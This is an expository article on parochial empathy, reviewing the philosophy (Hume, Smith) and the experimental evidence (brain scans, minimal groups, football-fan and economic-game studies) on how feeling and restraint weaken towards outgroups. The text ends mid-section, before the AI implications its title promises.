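# The parochial scope of human empathy: outgroups, other species and what it implies for AI

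## What are empathy and moral restraint, and what does it mean for them to be parochial?

Psychologists tend to use "empathy" to mean the capacity to feel something of what another being feels. People usually feel more for the pain of someone they count as one of their own than for the same pain in an outsider, and less still for the pain of most other animals. Researchers call this uneven empathy parochial, from the word for a parish. This unevenness also matters for conduct. Slave traders, conquerors and the perpetrators of massacres did things to outsiders that few of them would have done to a neighbour, and weak feeling for the victims is one of the first explanations people offer. Judging that explanation requires distinguishing several things that everyday speech groups together under "empathy" and "bias".

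### Feeling, understanding and caring

Suppose a passer-by sees a stranger whose hand has been crushed by a machine press. She winces and feels some of his pain and fright in a weaker form. This is affective empathy. The review *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain* gives a four-part definition of it by Frédérique de Vignemont and Tania Singer: the observer is in an emotional state; the state resembles the one she sees or imagines in the other person; seeing or imagining his state caused hers; and she knows that he is its source. The last condition separates empathy from emotion contagion, which babies already show, according to *Empathy and compassion* (2014). Below, "empathy" on its own means affective empathy.

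The passer-by may also work out that the man is in shock, fears for his job, and wants someone to switch off the machine. This is cognitive empathy, which psychologists also call perspective-taking or theory of mind. It means working out what another person thinks or feels, and someone can do this without sharing the feeling or caring about it.

Compassion is concern for the man's welfare, with a wish to help him. Klimecki (2015) stresses that the observer does not share this feeling with the sufferer, since he is in pain and she is worried about him. A nurse who has dressed hundreds of such injuries may no longer wince but still care a great deal. Sharing the pain can also become so unpleasant that the passer-by attends mostly to her own discomfort, a state called empathic distress, and she may relieve it by walking away.

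Now suppose the man at the controls is a torturer who put the hand there on purpose. He has to judge what his victim fears most, how much he can bear and when he is about to talk, so his cognitive empathy may be excellent. But he need not feel any of the pain, and he does not want it to stop. Some people even respond to suffering with the opposite feelings. *The dark side of empathy in narcissistic personality disorder* describes "contrast empathy" in people with antisocial personality disorder, which is a reaction of hate, or even joy, to a scene that makes most people feel compassion.

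The example of the torturer shows only that skill at reading other people is not evidence of goodwill towards them. It is less certain how cleanly cognitive and affective empathy separate in ordinary people. *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)* treats them as at least partly separable, while *Cold hearts and dark minds*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies), notes that some researchers doubt the distinction means much.

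### From noticing to holding back

Experiments on bias measure different things, which can be usefully arranged in a sequence: noticing that another being suffers, sharing the suffering, caring about it, and holding back from causing it.

Moral restraint means not doing a harm that one could do and would gain from, because of feeling, norm or principle. For example, a workshop owner could make more parts per hour by taking the safety guard off a press. He may leave it on because he cannot stand the thought of another crushed hand, because decent employers in his town do not remove guards, or because he believes it is wrong for anyone to profit by putting workers at risk of injury. Any of these reasons would make it moral restraint, whereas leaving the guard on because an inspector is coming would be prudence.

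Bias can enter at any link. At the noticing link, if the injured man belongs to a group the owner thinks of as interchangeable labour, the owner may hardly register that the accident happened to a particular person. *Minding the Gap* (Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe, 2015) tested this kind of attention. Participants read about good and bad events in the lives of people on two teams, then took a surprise memory test to see whether they remembered a person's team or what had happened to him. At the sharing link, the owner notices the injured hand but feels less than he would if it were his cousin's. He may even feel pleased, which Bruneau and colleagues call counter-empathy. At the caring link, he shares the man's distress but decides that the man was probably careless and that his own people come first. Even an owner who cares may fail to hold back if his moral rules protect only some people, so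 that he keeps the safety guard on the machine at home but removes it in his factory abroad.

A finding about one link therefore does not establish the next. Someone who feels less for an outsider may treat him no worse, because law or principle guides them instead, and someone who feels a good deal for him may harm him anyway. A link can also exist without the one before it, as with the nurse who cares without wincing.

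### Hume and Smith on partial sympathy

People observed that feeling fades with distance long before experiments tested it. In *Of compassion*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume explained why it should. He wrote "sympathy" because English did not yet have the word "empathy", which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, began as Edward Titchener's translation of the German *Einfühlung*.

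In Hume's account, an observer who sees the signs or causes of someone else's passion forms an idea of it, and if that idea is lively enough, it turns into the passion itself. We form livelier ideas of whatever is related to us, and all human beings are related to us by resemblance, so we pity even strangers. The same mechanism makes pity partial, because a weaker relation gives a fainter idea and so less feeling. Hume thought pity depends heavily on nearness and "even sight of the object", and he thought it obvious that people sympathize more with acquaintances than with strangers and more with their countrymen than with foreigners. In *Is empathy overrated?* (2017), the psychologist Bloom compares empathy to a spotlight with a narrow beam. Hume's sympathy comes close to affective empathy as defined above, but it is not yet compassion. Philip Mercer, quoted by the philosopher Andrew Cunningham,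 complained that it leaves out practical concern for the other person.

Hume thought that moral judgement could be less partial than feeling. People learn to correct for distance when they praise and blame, much as they know that a far-off house is bigger than it looks. But he admitted that the passions often don't change to match the corrected judgement.

Hume's friend Adam Smith illustrated the point in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) by imagining that an earthquake had swallowed the whole of China. A humane man in Europe would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, perhaps speculate about the effect on trade, and then calmly return to his business or pleasures. He would sleep soundly despite the ruin of a hundred million people he had never seen, yet would lie awake all night if he expected to lose his little finger the next day.

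Smith then asked whether this man would sacrifice the hundred million to save his finger, and answered that he would not; human nature "startles with horror at the thought". Since the man feels far more for his finger than for the hundred million, something other than feeling must hold him back. Smith called it "reason, principle, conscience", not "that feeble spark of benevolence". He described it as the view of an impartial spectator, an imagined third person with no particular connection to either side, who sees each of us as only one of a multitude. It follows that nobody may injure another for his own benefit, even when he would gain much more than the other would lose.

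In Smith's example, sharing has almost failed, caring lasts about as long as the conversation, and restraint holds. That restraint can hold when sharing and caring are this weak is an important possibility, but Smith supported it with little more than the reader's horror at an extreme case. People seldom choose harm so directly. The workshop owner chooses a faster press, which makes a crushed hand somewhat more likely. Smith also saw how much his answer depends on conscience. He wrote that as long as a man looks at a stranger's interests only from his own position, they can never restrain him from pursuing his own advantage, however ruinous to the stranger.

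### Us, them and the moral circle

An ingroup consists of those a person counts as "us" in a given situation, and an outgroup of those they count as "them". Gordon Allport, whose book *The Nature of Prejudice* (1954) shaped the field, held that the boundary varies with the person and the context, according to Brewer's *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999). The same man may be a foreigner at work and a fellow supporter at the football ground. Allport also thought that loyalties could be concentric, so that attachment to a family need not compete with attachment to a nation or to humankind.

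The moral circle, unlike the ingroup, is the set of beings whose interests a person or society takes to matter for their own sake. Supporters of a rival club are an outgroup, but almost everyone thinks their injuries matter. A caged hen may fall outside both the ingroup and the circle. Speciesism and dehumanization are two common ways of moving a being towards the edge of the circle. Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. Dehumanization means perceiving or describing people as less than fully human, for example as animals, objects or beings with little inner life.

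Empathy or restraint is parochial when it is stronger towards the ingroup than towards others, however the ingroup is defined. The term is descriptive, and whether parochialism is a fault is open to argument. Moral universalism holds that strangers deserve the same moral weight as one's own family, community or nation, while communal morality holds that one owes more to one's own. Adam Smith accepted parts of both views. He thought a man who felt no more for the death of his own son than for that of another man's son was a bad father, and he saw no use in grieving over people one can neither help nor hurt. But he also thought it wrong to injure an outsider for gain.

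A parochial pattern can arise from extra warmth for the ingroup, from indifference to the outgroup, or from hostility to it. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, separate these with a simple formula for how much a person values an outcome:

*u = x + α·xᵢ + γ·xₒ*

Here *x* is what the person gets, *xᵢ* is what a member of the ingroup gets and *xₒ* is what a member of the outgroup gets. She gives weight α to what the ingroup member gets and weight γ to what the outgroup member gets. If γ equals α she is a universalist, and if γ is lower than α she favours her ingroup. She wishes the outsider some good if γ is above zero, is indifferent to him if it is zero, and wishes him harm if it is below zero. The table shows what a woman with α = 0.5, to whom a dollar for an ingroup member is worth fifty cents of her own, would do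 to an outsider at four made-up values of γ.

| Weight on the outsider (γ) | Gives up $1 to help him | Takes $1 at his expense |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (universalist) | if he gains more than $2 | if he loses less than $2 |
| 0.2 (more warmth for the ingroup) | if he gains more than $5 | if he loses less than $5 |
| 0 (indifference) | never | whatever he loses |
| −0.2 (hostility) | never; pays $1 to make him lose more than $5 | whatever he loses |

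Indifference and hostility look the same in the right-hand column. A person who bears an outsider no ill will but gives his losses no weight will ruin him for a dollar unless a norm or principle of the kind Smith had in mind stops her. Hostility adds a readiness to do harm even when there is nothing to gain. Few people seem to be completely indifferent or hostile to outsiders. In five studies, Böhm and colleagues asked participants to divide money between an ingroup member and an outgroup member. A little over half of the 2,156 measurements were universalist, and most of the rest were weakly parochial.

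Brewer, following Allport, argues that people can be loyal to their own group without hating outsiders. Scholars had long assumed that the two go together, and the sociologist William Graham Sumner claimed in 1906 that both grow out of the same struggle for resources. Brewer points to experiments with minimal groups, which are defined only by a trivial label. People in these groups favour their own side when handing out rewards but largely stop doing so when handing out burdens. Favouritism can still do serious damage without malice. *With malice toward none* (2014) argues that unequal treatment arises at least as readily from helping members of an advantaged group as from harming members of a disadvantaged one. Brewer adds that there is little distance between not trusting outsiders and actively distrusting them, and that a sense of threat or moral superiority can move a group from one to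 the other.

### Putting a number on the bias

Researchers usually measure intergroup empathy bias by subtracting a person's empathy for outgroup members from their empathy for ingroup members in the same situation. Bruneau and colleagues randomly assigned American participants to one of two teams, the Eagles or the Rattlers, competing for a small cash prize. Each participant read about sixteen instances of good or bad luck, half involving teammates and half involving rivals, and used a slider to report how good or bad each one made them feel. Among those who read about mild events with no further description of the person, empathy averaged 67.8 out of 100 for teammates and 55.4 for rivals, a gap of 12.4 points. An experiment would need a neutral person as a baseline to determine whether participants felt extra empathy for teammates or less empathy for rivals than they would for a stranger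 with no team.

Points on different sliders are hard to compare, so researchers convert such gaps into a standardized effect size, *d*, by dividing the average gap by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual results scatter around the average. For mild and serious events combined, again without descriptions, the average gap was 11.3 points and the standard deviation of the gaps was 17.6, so *d* = 11.3 / 17.6, or about 0.64. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the individual gaps follow a bell curve, a *d* of 0.64 means that roughly three in four people felt more for their teammates, and the rest felt as much or more for the rivals. Some researchers divide by the standard deviation of the raw scores instead, which gives a somewhat different figure, so values of *d* from different studies are not always comparable.

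Among 171 German students, Böhm and colleagues found a correlation (*r*) of 0.30, which they call medium-sized, between a personality trait that covers honesty and fairness and a less parochial way of dividing money. Correlations run from −1 (one measure always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Squaring 0.30 gives 0.09, so the trait accounts for about 9% of the variation in how parochially students divided the money, and many students who score high on it can still be parochial.

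Sumner's claim implies a strong positive correlation between a group's regard for itself and its distance from others. Brewer and Donald Campbell looked for one among 30 ethnic groups in East Africa. Almost all of the groups rated themselves above their neighbours on qualities such as honesty and friendliness, but the correlation between self-regard and social distance from outgroups was about .00. With only 30 groups, the study could have missed a modest correlation in either direction, but probably not a strong one. Attachment to one's own group does seem to go with dislike of an outgroup when the two groups are in conflict. In a study of Black South Africans that Brewer reports, John Duckitt and Thobi Mphuthing found that people who identified more strongly with their own group thought worse of Afrikaners, but not of English-speaking whites.

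## How much does empathic feeling weaken at a group boundary?

Bruneau and colleagues relied on what participants reported to measure the gap in empathy between Eagles and Rattlers, and few people mind admitting that they care less about a Rattler. Race is a more sensitive subject. *Neurocognitive Basis of Racial Ingroup Bias in Empathy*, Han's review of brain research, argues that what people report about racial bias in their empathy depends on how much open discrimination their culture tolerates. Some still report a bias. In one experiment Han describes, white undergraduates and nursing professionals watched videos of Black and white patients in real pain and said they felt more for the white patients. But when participants report no difference, a researcher can't tell whether they feel none or are being polite. Much of the work on race has therefore looked for signs of empathy in the brain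 and body, which people can't control as easily as what they say.

Most of these studies use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen to roughly estimate activity in different parts of the brain. Two regions regularly become more active when people watch someone get hurt: the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies along the midline towards the front. Both also respond to a person's own pain. Han cites evidence that this overlap is more than a coincidence. A placebo painkiller weakened the brain's response both to people's own pain and to other people's, and naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's opioids, undid both effects.

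In 2009, Xu and colleagues used this method to compare responses to ingroup and outgroup pain. They showed Chinese and white participants clips of Chinese and white faces being pricked by a needle or touched by a cotton swab. The swab clips provided a baseline for the response to the face and the touch, so any extra response to the needle should reflect the pain. Molenberghs and Louis (2018) report in *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* that seeing ingroup faces in pain raised activity in both the insula and the cingulate, whereas seeing outgroup faces in pain produced no increase in the cingulate. Each set of faces was the ingroup for one group of participants and the outgroup for the other, so the result is hard to attribute to one set of actors looking more hurt.

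The study could not show why the response was weaker. A face of another race may be less familiar, look less like one's own, or bring to mind a stereotype, and any of these might weaken the response.

### The violet hand

Avenanti, Sirigu and Aglioti (2010), in *Racial bias reduces empathic sensorimotor resonance with other-race pain*, tried to separate prejudice from unfamiliarity by including a hand of a colour no human has. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a magnetic pulse over the motor cortex makes a hand muscle twitch. The size of the twitch shows how excitable the pathway from brain to muscle is. When someone watches a needle sink deep into another person's hand muscle, the pulse makes the same muscle in their own hand twitch less. According to *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy*, a review of this work, the effect is confined to the matching muscle,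 does not appear for a pinprick, and is larger in people who think the needle hurts more.

Black and white participants in Italy showed this reaction when the needle entered a hand of their own skin colour, but Avenanti and colleagues found no sign of it when the hand belonged to the racial outgroup. A hand dyed violet did produce the reaction, although it was the least familiar of the three, which suggests that unfamiliarity alone doesn't abolish it. Avenanti and colleagues concluded that people react to a stranger's pain by default and that racial bias can eliminate the reaction for a particular group. The difference between reactions to own-group and outgroup hands was larger in participants with stronger implicit bias. Researchers usually measure this bias with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly someone pairs each racial group with good and bad words.

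Not every bodily reaction disappeared. National Geographic's *Racial bias weakens our ability to feel someone else’s pain* reports that the needle in the experiment made participants' palms sweat whichever hand it entered, but that the sweating came later when the hand belonged to another racial group.

A team that overlapped with the earlier one got less clear results in *Their pain is not Our pain*. Azevedo, Macaluso and colleagues scanned 14 white Italians and 13 Black Africans living in Italy while they watched a syringe pierce white, black and violet hands or a cotton bud touch them. The researchers predicted beforehand that the violet hand would draw a stronger response than the other-race hand if racial attitudes alone caused the bias, and a weaker one if unfamiliarity caused most of it. The table compares their results with the earlier one.

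| Response to pain | Own-race hand | Other-race hand | Violet hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle response (Avenanti and colleagues) | present | none found | present |
| Pupil widening (Azevedo and colleagues) | largest | middle | smallest |
| Left anterior insula (Azevedo and colleagues) | largest | smaller | smaller |
| Middle part of the cingulate (Azevedo and colleagues) | larger | larger | smaller |
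| How painful it looked (Azevedo and colleagues) | same | same | same |

Pupil and cingulate responses fall in the order expected if unfamiliarity weakens them. Attitudes seem to matter too. Participants with more implicit bias had a larger difference between their left insula responses to own-race and other-race pain (*r* = 0.58), and the correlation held after the team accounted for how familiar and similar the hands seemed. The violet hand therefore rules out only the claim that unfamiliarity by itself abolishes the muscle's response to pain. Unfamiliarity may well weaken a person's emotional response, and prejudice can weaken it further.

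The last row of the table shows how much participants thought the needle hurt the other person, which is a measure of cognitive empathy. Their answers were much the same for all three hands. They knew that the outsider was in pain, so any lack of empathy was in what they felt.

### Rivals and other strangers

Empathic responses can weaken even between groups with no history of slavery, segregation or war, such as two universities. In a study that Molenberghs and Louis describe, students watched people from their own and other universities in pain. The insula and cingulate responded less to an outsider's pain if he came from a competing university. The researchers found no such drop if his university posed no threat to the standing of the students' own, so belonging to a different university was not enough to weaken the response.

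Random teams are a stricter test of whether a group label alone affects empathy. In *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain*, Contreras-Huerta, Baker and colleagues (2013) put participants in one of two mixed-race teams, then showed them teammates and non-teammates of both races receiving painful or painless touches. On questionnaires and implicit tests, participants identified with their teammates regardless of race. In the scanner, however, they responded more to the pain of people of their own race, and team membership had no significant effect.

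Other experiments suggest that assigning people to new teams can change racial bias in responses to pain. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Racial Bias in Neural Response for Pain Is Modulated by Minimal Group*, combined Chinese and Western faces with minimal groups in much the same way and concluded that the groups did alter the bias. *Understanding racial bias through electroencephalography*, a review of studies that record the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, describes a 2012 experiment by Sheng and Han. In Asian participants, an early brain wave called the P2 was larger for Asian faces in pain than for white faces in pain. The response to white faces in pain rose when Sheng and Han asked participants to attend to what each person was feeling, or put white people on the participants' team.

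These results do not settle how much a group label alone affects empathy. The Eagles and Rattlers were also random teams, yet they showed a clear gap in empathy. The cash prize may explain that gap, but the studies differ in too many other ways, including what they measured, to be sure.

The strength of the bias may also depend on how important the group is to the observer. Molenberghs and Louis report an experiment in which African-American and white American participants looked at people of both groups in a natural disaster or at a picnic. The African-American participants showed a larger extra response to their own group's suffering than the white participants did in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the middle of the forehead that is active when people think about other minds. They also identified more strongly with their group, which the researchers considered the most likely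 reason for the difference. If so, the same visible boundary can produce a strong bias in one person and hardly any in another.

Rivalry can also replace empathy with *Schadenfreude*, or pleasure at someone else's misfortune. Molenberghs and Louis link this pleasure, when the victim belongs to an outgroup, to activity in parts of the brain that respond to rewards. Much of the evidence comes from sports fans. Azevedo and colleagues cite a 2011 study of baseball fans by Cikara and colleagues, which found a stronger insula response to bad experiences for a person's own side than for the rival's. *The influence of group membership on the neural correlates involved in empathy* reports that among Hein's football fans, a rival's pain was associated with more activity in the ventral striatum, a reward area deep in the brain.

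Activity in the striatum is an uncertain sign of pleasure. *The neural underpinnings of intergroup social cognition* (Merritt, MacCormack and colleagues, 2021) cites work in which the ventral striatum was more active for ingroup members, presumably because people like seeing them. A rival's pain might also feel deserved, and pain can feel deserved even when no group is involved. Han describes an experiment in which people watched two strangers in pain after one had treated them fairly in a game and the other had cheated. The insula responded less to the cheat's pain. Some of what looks like a group boundary among rival fans may therefore be dislike of what the rivals have done, or what people believe they have done.

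### What the pooled studies agree on

Han finds "consistent evidence" of stronger responses to same-race pain in several brain regions, at several moments after the image appears, and in several ethnic groups. Merritt and colleagues instead collected 50 fMRI studies from 2000 to 2018, containing 116 comparisons of ingroup and outgroup, and tested whether the reported peaks of activity clustered in the same places more often than expected by chance.

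Across all tasks, from looking at faces to guessing intentions, some comparisons found the anterior insula more active for the ingroup and others found it more active for the outgroup. The outgroup result was more reliable. This is probably because the insula does several jobs, rather than because people often empathize more with outsiders. Its upper part is associated with attention to anything that stands out, such as an unfamiliar face.

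The results are closer to Han's when the tasks involve empathy. In 20 comparisons of empathy across racial lines, Merritt and colleagues found that the right anterior insula was more consistently active for the ingroup, as was the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, an area near the top of the brain's midline that helps people work out what others think. Across all 25 empathy comparisons, which included other kinds of groups, only the prefrontal difference remained. Because only the other five comparisons were not about race, the scans provide very little evidence about nationality, religion, politics or class.

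Merritt and colleagues also found that areas associated with movement and deliberate control were more consistently active when people empathized with outsiders. They tentatively suggest that feeling for an outsider takes more effort. That would fit Sheng and Han's finding that an instruction to attend to someone's feelings raised the response to other-race pain, and it is a more hopeful explanation than an absence of feeling.

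### How far to trust the scans

Merritt and colleagues used a method that counts where activity appears but does not measure how large the difference is, even when fifty studies find it in the same location. Their analysis also covered only published studies, and experiments that found no bias may have been harder to publish.

Small samples make this worse. Suppose 27 people, the number Azevedo and colleagues scanned, each see ingroup and outgroup pain, and the true gap is small, with *d* = 0.2. To reach statistical significance, the sample would have to show a gap of about 0.4. That would happen in roughly one in six studies, and each of those would exaggerate the true gap at least twofold. If journals prefer significant results, the published studies can agree on a substantial gap even though the true one is small. The small sample also makes the correlation between implicit bias and insula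 activity imprecise. With 27 people, a measured *r* of 0.58 is compatible with true values from about 0.25 to 0.79.

When Azevedo and colleagues searched the whole brain for regions that responded more to own-race than to other-race pain, none passed their threshold. A cluster in the left insula did pass when they compared own-race hands with other-race and violet hands combined, and they then used that cluster to compare own-race with other-race pain. They were likely to find a difference there, because they had selected the cluster partly for its stronger response to own-race hands. Two other regions gave a fairer test, because the team took their locations from an earlier meta-analysis of pain empathy, and neither showed a reliable difference between own-race and other-race pain. Pupil responses did show one, and this result is stronger evidence than the insula result because it didn't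 depend on choosing a brain region.

Another difficulty is inferring feeling from brain activity, which Merritt and colleagues call reverse inference. A weak insula response to an outsider's pain could mean that the observer shared less of the pain or paid less attention to it. Han partly answers this with evidence that activity in the insula and cingulate rises with how bad observers judge the pain to be, and that electrical recordings track how unpleasant they find it to watch. These links make the brain response decent evidence about empathy in general, but weaker evidence that a particular difference in response to two groups reflects a difference in feeling, since attention could also produce it.

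The most useful estimate is the *d* of 0.64 that Bruneau and colleagues found between the Eagles and the Rattlers, who were in open competition. For groups that merely differ, a sensible guess is that the gap is smaller and sometimes vanishes. When people watch others in physical pain, they fairly reliably respond less to those of another race, but the size of the difference can't be estimated from the scans. The scans also don't justify the claim that people feel nothing for those of another race. People still sweated and their pupils still widened in response to an outsider's pain, though later or less strongly.

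## Does weaker feeling change what people do to one another?

An observer's insula responds a little less to an outsider's pain, but this gap in feeling matters to the outsider only if it makes people less likely to help him or more willing to hurt him. That depends on whether empathy influences behavior at all.

### Taking someone else's shocks

In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues asked 44 female students to watch another student, Elaine, receive a series of electric shocks. Elaine was really an actress on videotape. When she began to react badly, the experimenter asked the observer whether she would take the remaining shocks in Elaine's place.

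People might help Elaine because they want her suffering to end, or because they want to stop feeling upset by it. To separate the two motives, Batson told half the observers they could leave after the second of ten trials and the other half they would have to watch all ten. Observers who only want relief should leave if they can. Batson also varied how much the observers were likely to feel, by showing them a questionnaire on which Elaine's interests and values looked either much like their own or very different.

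When Elaine seemed similar to them, 91% of observers who were free to leave offered to take her place, as did 82% of those who had to keep watching. When she seemed different, 64% of those who had to keep watching offered, but only 18% of those who could leave did. It seems that few of the observers who thought her different offered for her sake rather than to stop having to watch her. She seemed different only because of her answers to a questionnaire, not because she belonged to another group.

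Batson called the motive for helping empathic concern, which In-Mind's *Altruism* describes as feeling for another person rather than feeling as she does. That makes it closer to compassion than to affective empathy. Robert Cialdini later objected that people see something of themselves in a person they feel close to, so helping her may not be wholly selfless. This objection matters to a theory of altruism but much less here, because the dissimilar Elaine goes without help under either explanation.

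The motive also has limits. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes a follow-up from 1983 in which women watched Elaine and men watched a man named Charlie. When Batson's team made the shocks sound clearly painful in one version, even observers who reported more concern than distress tended to leave if they could.

### A weak link with aggression

Batson's observers chose whether to relieve harm that someone else was doing. Empathy might have more or less influence on whether people harm others themselves. *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (2014), by David Vachon, Donald Lynam and Jarrod Johnson, pooled 106 effect sizes from studies of students, criminals and other adults. Less empathic people were only slightly more aggressive (*r* = −.11), and empathy accounted for about 1% of the variation in aggression. The correlation was −.20 for verbal aggression, −.12 for physical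 aggression and −.09 for sexual aggression. The result surprised Vachon and colleagues because many treatment programmes for violent offenders try to teach empathy.

Empathy seems to predict helping better. *The relation of empathy and defending in bullying*, another meta-analysis, reports a correlation of about .33 between empathy and standing up for a bullied child, which means empathy accounts for about 11% of the variation in defending.

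The link with aggression may be weak partly because most of the questionnaires ask people how empathic they are in general. A man thinking of his family and friends can truthfully report tender feelings for others, yet have none for the man he punches outside a bar. Takamatsu (2018), in *Turning off the empathy switch*, asked about a particular victim instead. In imaginary dilemmas where harming one person would save several others, participants who felt less concern for that person were more likely to choose to harm them. This is some evidence that feeling for the victim matters, although people who sacrifice one person to save several are hardly being cruel.

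Vachon's result rules out the simple explanation that most aggressive people have little empathy. But people with ordinary empathy may still harm those for whom they feel little of it.

### Points and money

Henri Tajfel invented minimal groups to find out how little it takes for people to discriminate. In one experiment published in 1971, he and his colleagues told teenage schoolboys in Bristol that they were grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, though the groups were random. Each boy then divided points worth small sums of money between two other boys, knowing only their code numbers and groups. He could not give himself anything.

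Tajfel offered fixed pairs of payments in sets he called matrices. One matrix had thirteen pairs, running from 7 points for the ingroup boy and 1 for the outgroup boy to 19 and 25. The table shows six of the pairs.

| Ingroup boy | Outgroup boy | Ingroup's lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | +6 | 8 |
| 10 | 7 | +3 | 17 |
| 12 | 11 | +1 | 23 |
| 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| 16 | 19 | −3 | 35 |
| 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |

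A boy should choose 19/25 whether he wants as much as possible for his own group or for everyone. Choosing 13/13 makes the payments equal, but the ingroup boy gets 6 fewer points than under 19/25 and the outgroup boy gets 12 fewer. Choosing 7/1 gives the ingroup its largest lead, but the ingroup boy gets 12 fewer points than under 19/25.

Across matrices of this kind, the boys accepted fewer points for their own group to stay ahead of the other. They also cared about fairness, so they tended to choose options near the equal split, on the side that favoured their own group, rather than 7/1.

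The boys seem to have cared about how the ingroup boy's points compared with the outgroup boy's, which Böhm and colleagues' formula leaves out. Ill will as the formula defines it does not easily explain their choices. Each step towards 19/25 gives the ingroup boy one more point and the outgroup boy two more, which is worth α + 2γ to the person choosing. Even the hostile woman in the earlier table, with α = 0.5 and γ = −0.2, would value each step at 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 and so go all the way to 19/25.

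Many later experiments have used real money that participants could have kept. Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu pooled them in *In-group favoritism in cooperation* (2014) and found that people cooperate more with ingroup members (*d* = 0.32). If cooperation follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen person dealing with an ingroup member would be more cooperative than one dealing with an outsider about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. Balliet and colleagues also concluded that the difference comes from extra cooperation with the ingroup, not from treating outsiders worse than strangers whose group is unknown. Romano, Sutter and colleagues reported the bias between nations as well, not just between groups labelled in a laboratory, in *National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (2021).

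### Football fans in pain

None of these money games measured what people felt. *Neural responses to ingroup and outgroup members' suffering predict individual differences in costly helping* (Hein, Silani and colleagues, 2010) measured both feeling and helping in the same people. According to Big Think, the participants were 16 men from a Zurich fan club, and each met two students working with the researchers, one posing as a fellow fan and the other as a fan of the main rival team. In the scanner, each participant received painful shocks to the hand and watched the other two men receive them.

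When one of the other men was about to be shocked, each participant could then take half of the pain himself, watch a football video while the man suffered, or watch the man suffer. Participants offered to share a fellow fan's pain more often than a rival's. The anterior insula also responded more strongly to a fellow fan's pain, and Molenberghs and Louis report that the men whose insula response differed most between fellow fans and rivals also differed most in their willingness to help the two groups. Participants' refusal to help a rival was associated with activity in the nucleus accumbens, part of the same ventral striatum that responded to the rival's pain.

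This is the most direct evidence that the gap in feeling and the gap in help go together, but it comes from only 16 men, so the correlation is probably exaggerated. The scans also cannot show that the insula response caused the help, because dislike of the rival could have lowered both.

According to Big Think, the men chose to watch the other man suffer in only nine of 144 decisions. Most of those who refused to help chose to watch the football instead.

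In *Identity and Emergency Intervention* (2005), Mark Levine and colleagues changed who belonged to the ingroup but kept the victims the same. In the first study, Manchester United supporters at an English university filled in a questionnaire about their love of the club. On the way to another building, each supporter saw a runner slip, clutch his ankle and groan. The runner was an actor in a Manchester United shirt, a Liverpool shirt or a plain one. In the second study, the researchers instead asked United supporters about being football fans in general and told them the research was about the good side of the game. The table shows how many stopped to help.

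| Runner's shirt | After questions about United | After questions about football fans |
|---|---|---|
| Manchester United | 12 of 13 | 8 of 10 |
| Liverpool | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Plain | 4 of 12 | 2 of 9 |

Thinking about football in general for a few minutes was apparently enough for United supporters to include a Liverpool fan in their group. The man in the plain shirt gained nothing from this because he was still outside the wider group. He also provides a neutral baseline, which the contest between Eagles and Rattlers lacked. In the first study, supporters helped the Liverpool fan about as often as the man in the plain shirt, so they seem to have been favouring a fellow United fan rather than punishing a rival. The numbers are small, and Levine did not measure empathy, so the people who stopped may have had another motive, such as a sense of obligation to a fellow fan.

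### Ingroup love and outgroup hate

Researchers call a willingness to sacrifice for one's own group "in-group love" and a wish to hurt the other group "out-group hate". In *Parochial Altruism*, Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) trace the idea that the two evolved together back to Darwin. The two motives are hard to tell apart in a war or a football match, where helping one side usually means hurting the other.

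In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv designed a game that separates the desire to help one's own group from the desire to harm another. Two groups of three play, and each player has ten tokens. A player earns 2 units of money for each token she keeps. If she puts a token in a harmless pool, each member of her group, herself included, earns 1 unit. If she puts it in a harmful pool, each member of her group still earns 1 unit, but each member of the other group loses 1 unit.

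In Böhm and colleagues' formula, α is the weight a player gives to a teammate's payoff and γ the weight given to an outsider's. A token in the harmless pool costs the player one unit and gives one to each of two teammates, so it is worth −1 + 2α. A token in the harmful pool also takes one unit from each of three outsiders, so it is worth −1 + 2α − 3γ. Because the pools differ only by 3γ, a hostile player should choose the harmful pool, a player who wishes outsiders any good at all should choose the harmless one, and an indifferent player has no reason to prefer either.

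Players who contributed chose the harmless pool almost every time. If most of them had been indifferent to outsiders, the harmful pool should have received many more tokens, so they either gave some weight to the outsiders' losses or followed a norm against causing needless harm. When teammates could talk beforehand, they gave more to the harmless pool but no more to the harmful one. But in a comparison game that offered only the harmful pool, players did contribute to it. They were prepared to hurt outsiders when that was the only way to benefit their own group, a choice people also face in a war or a land grab.

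These groups existed only for the length of the experiment. In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) studied groups with real grievances. They proposed that the gap between a person's empathy for insiders and for outsiders would predict behaviour better than the person's overall empathy. They adapted the test they had used with the Eagles and Rattlers, telling 84 Americans that they were on an English-speaking team competing with Arabic speakers. The participants could then solve up to twenty extra puzzles, each earning ten cents for the Arab Red Crescent. A week later, 68 of them said what share of US visas should go to Arabs and divided a bonus between victims of the Boston Marathon bombing and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen.

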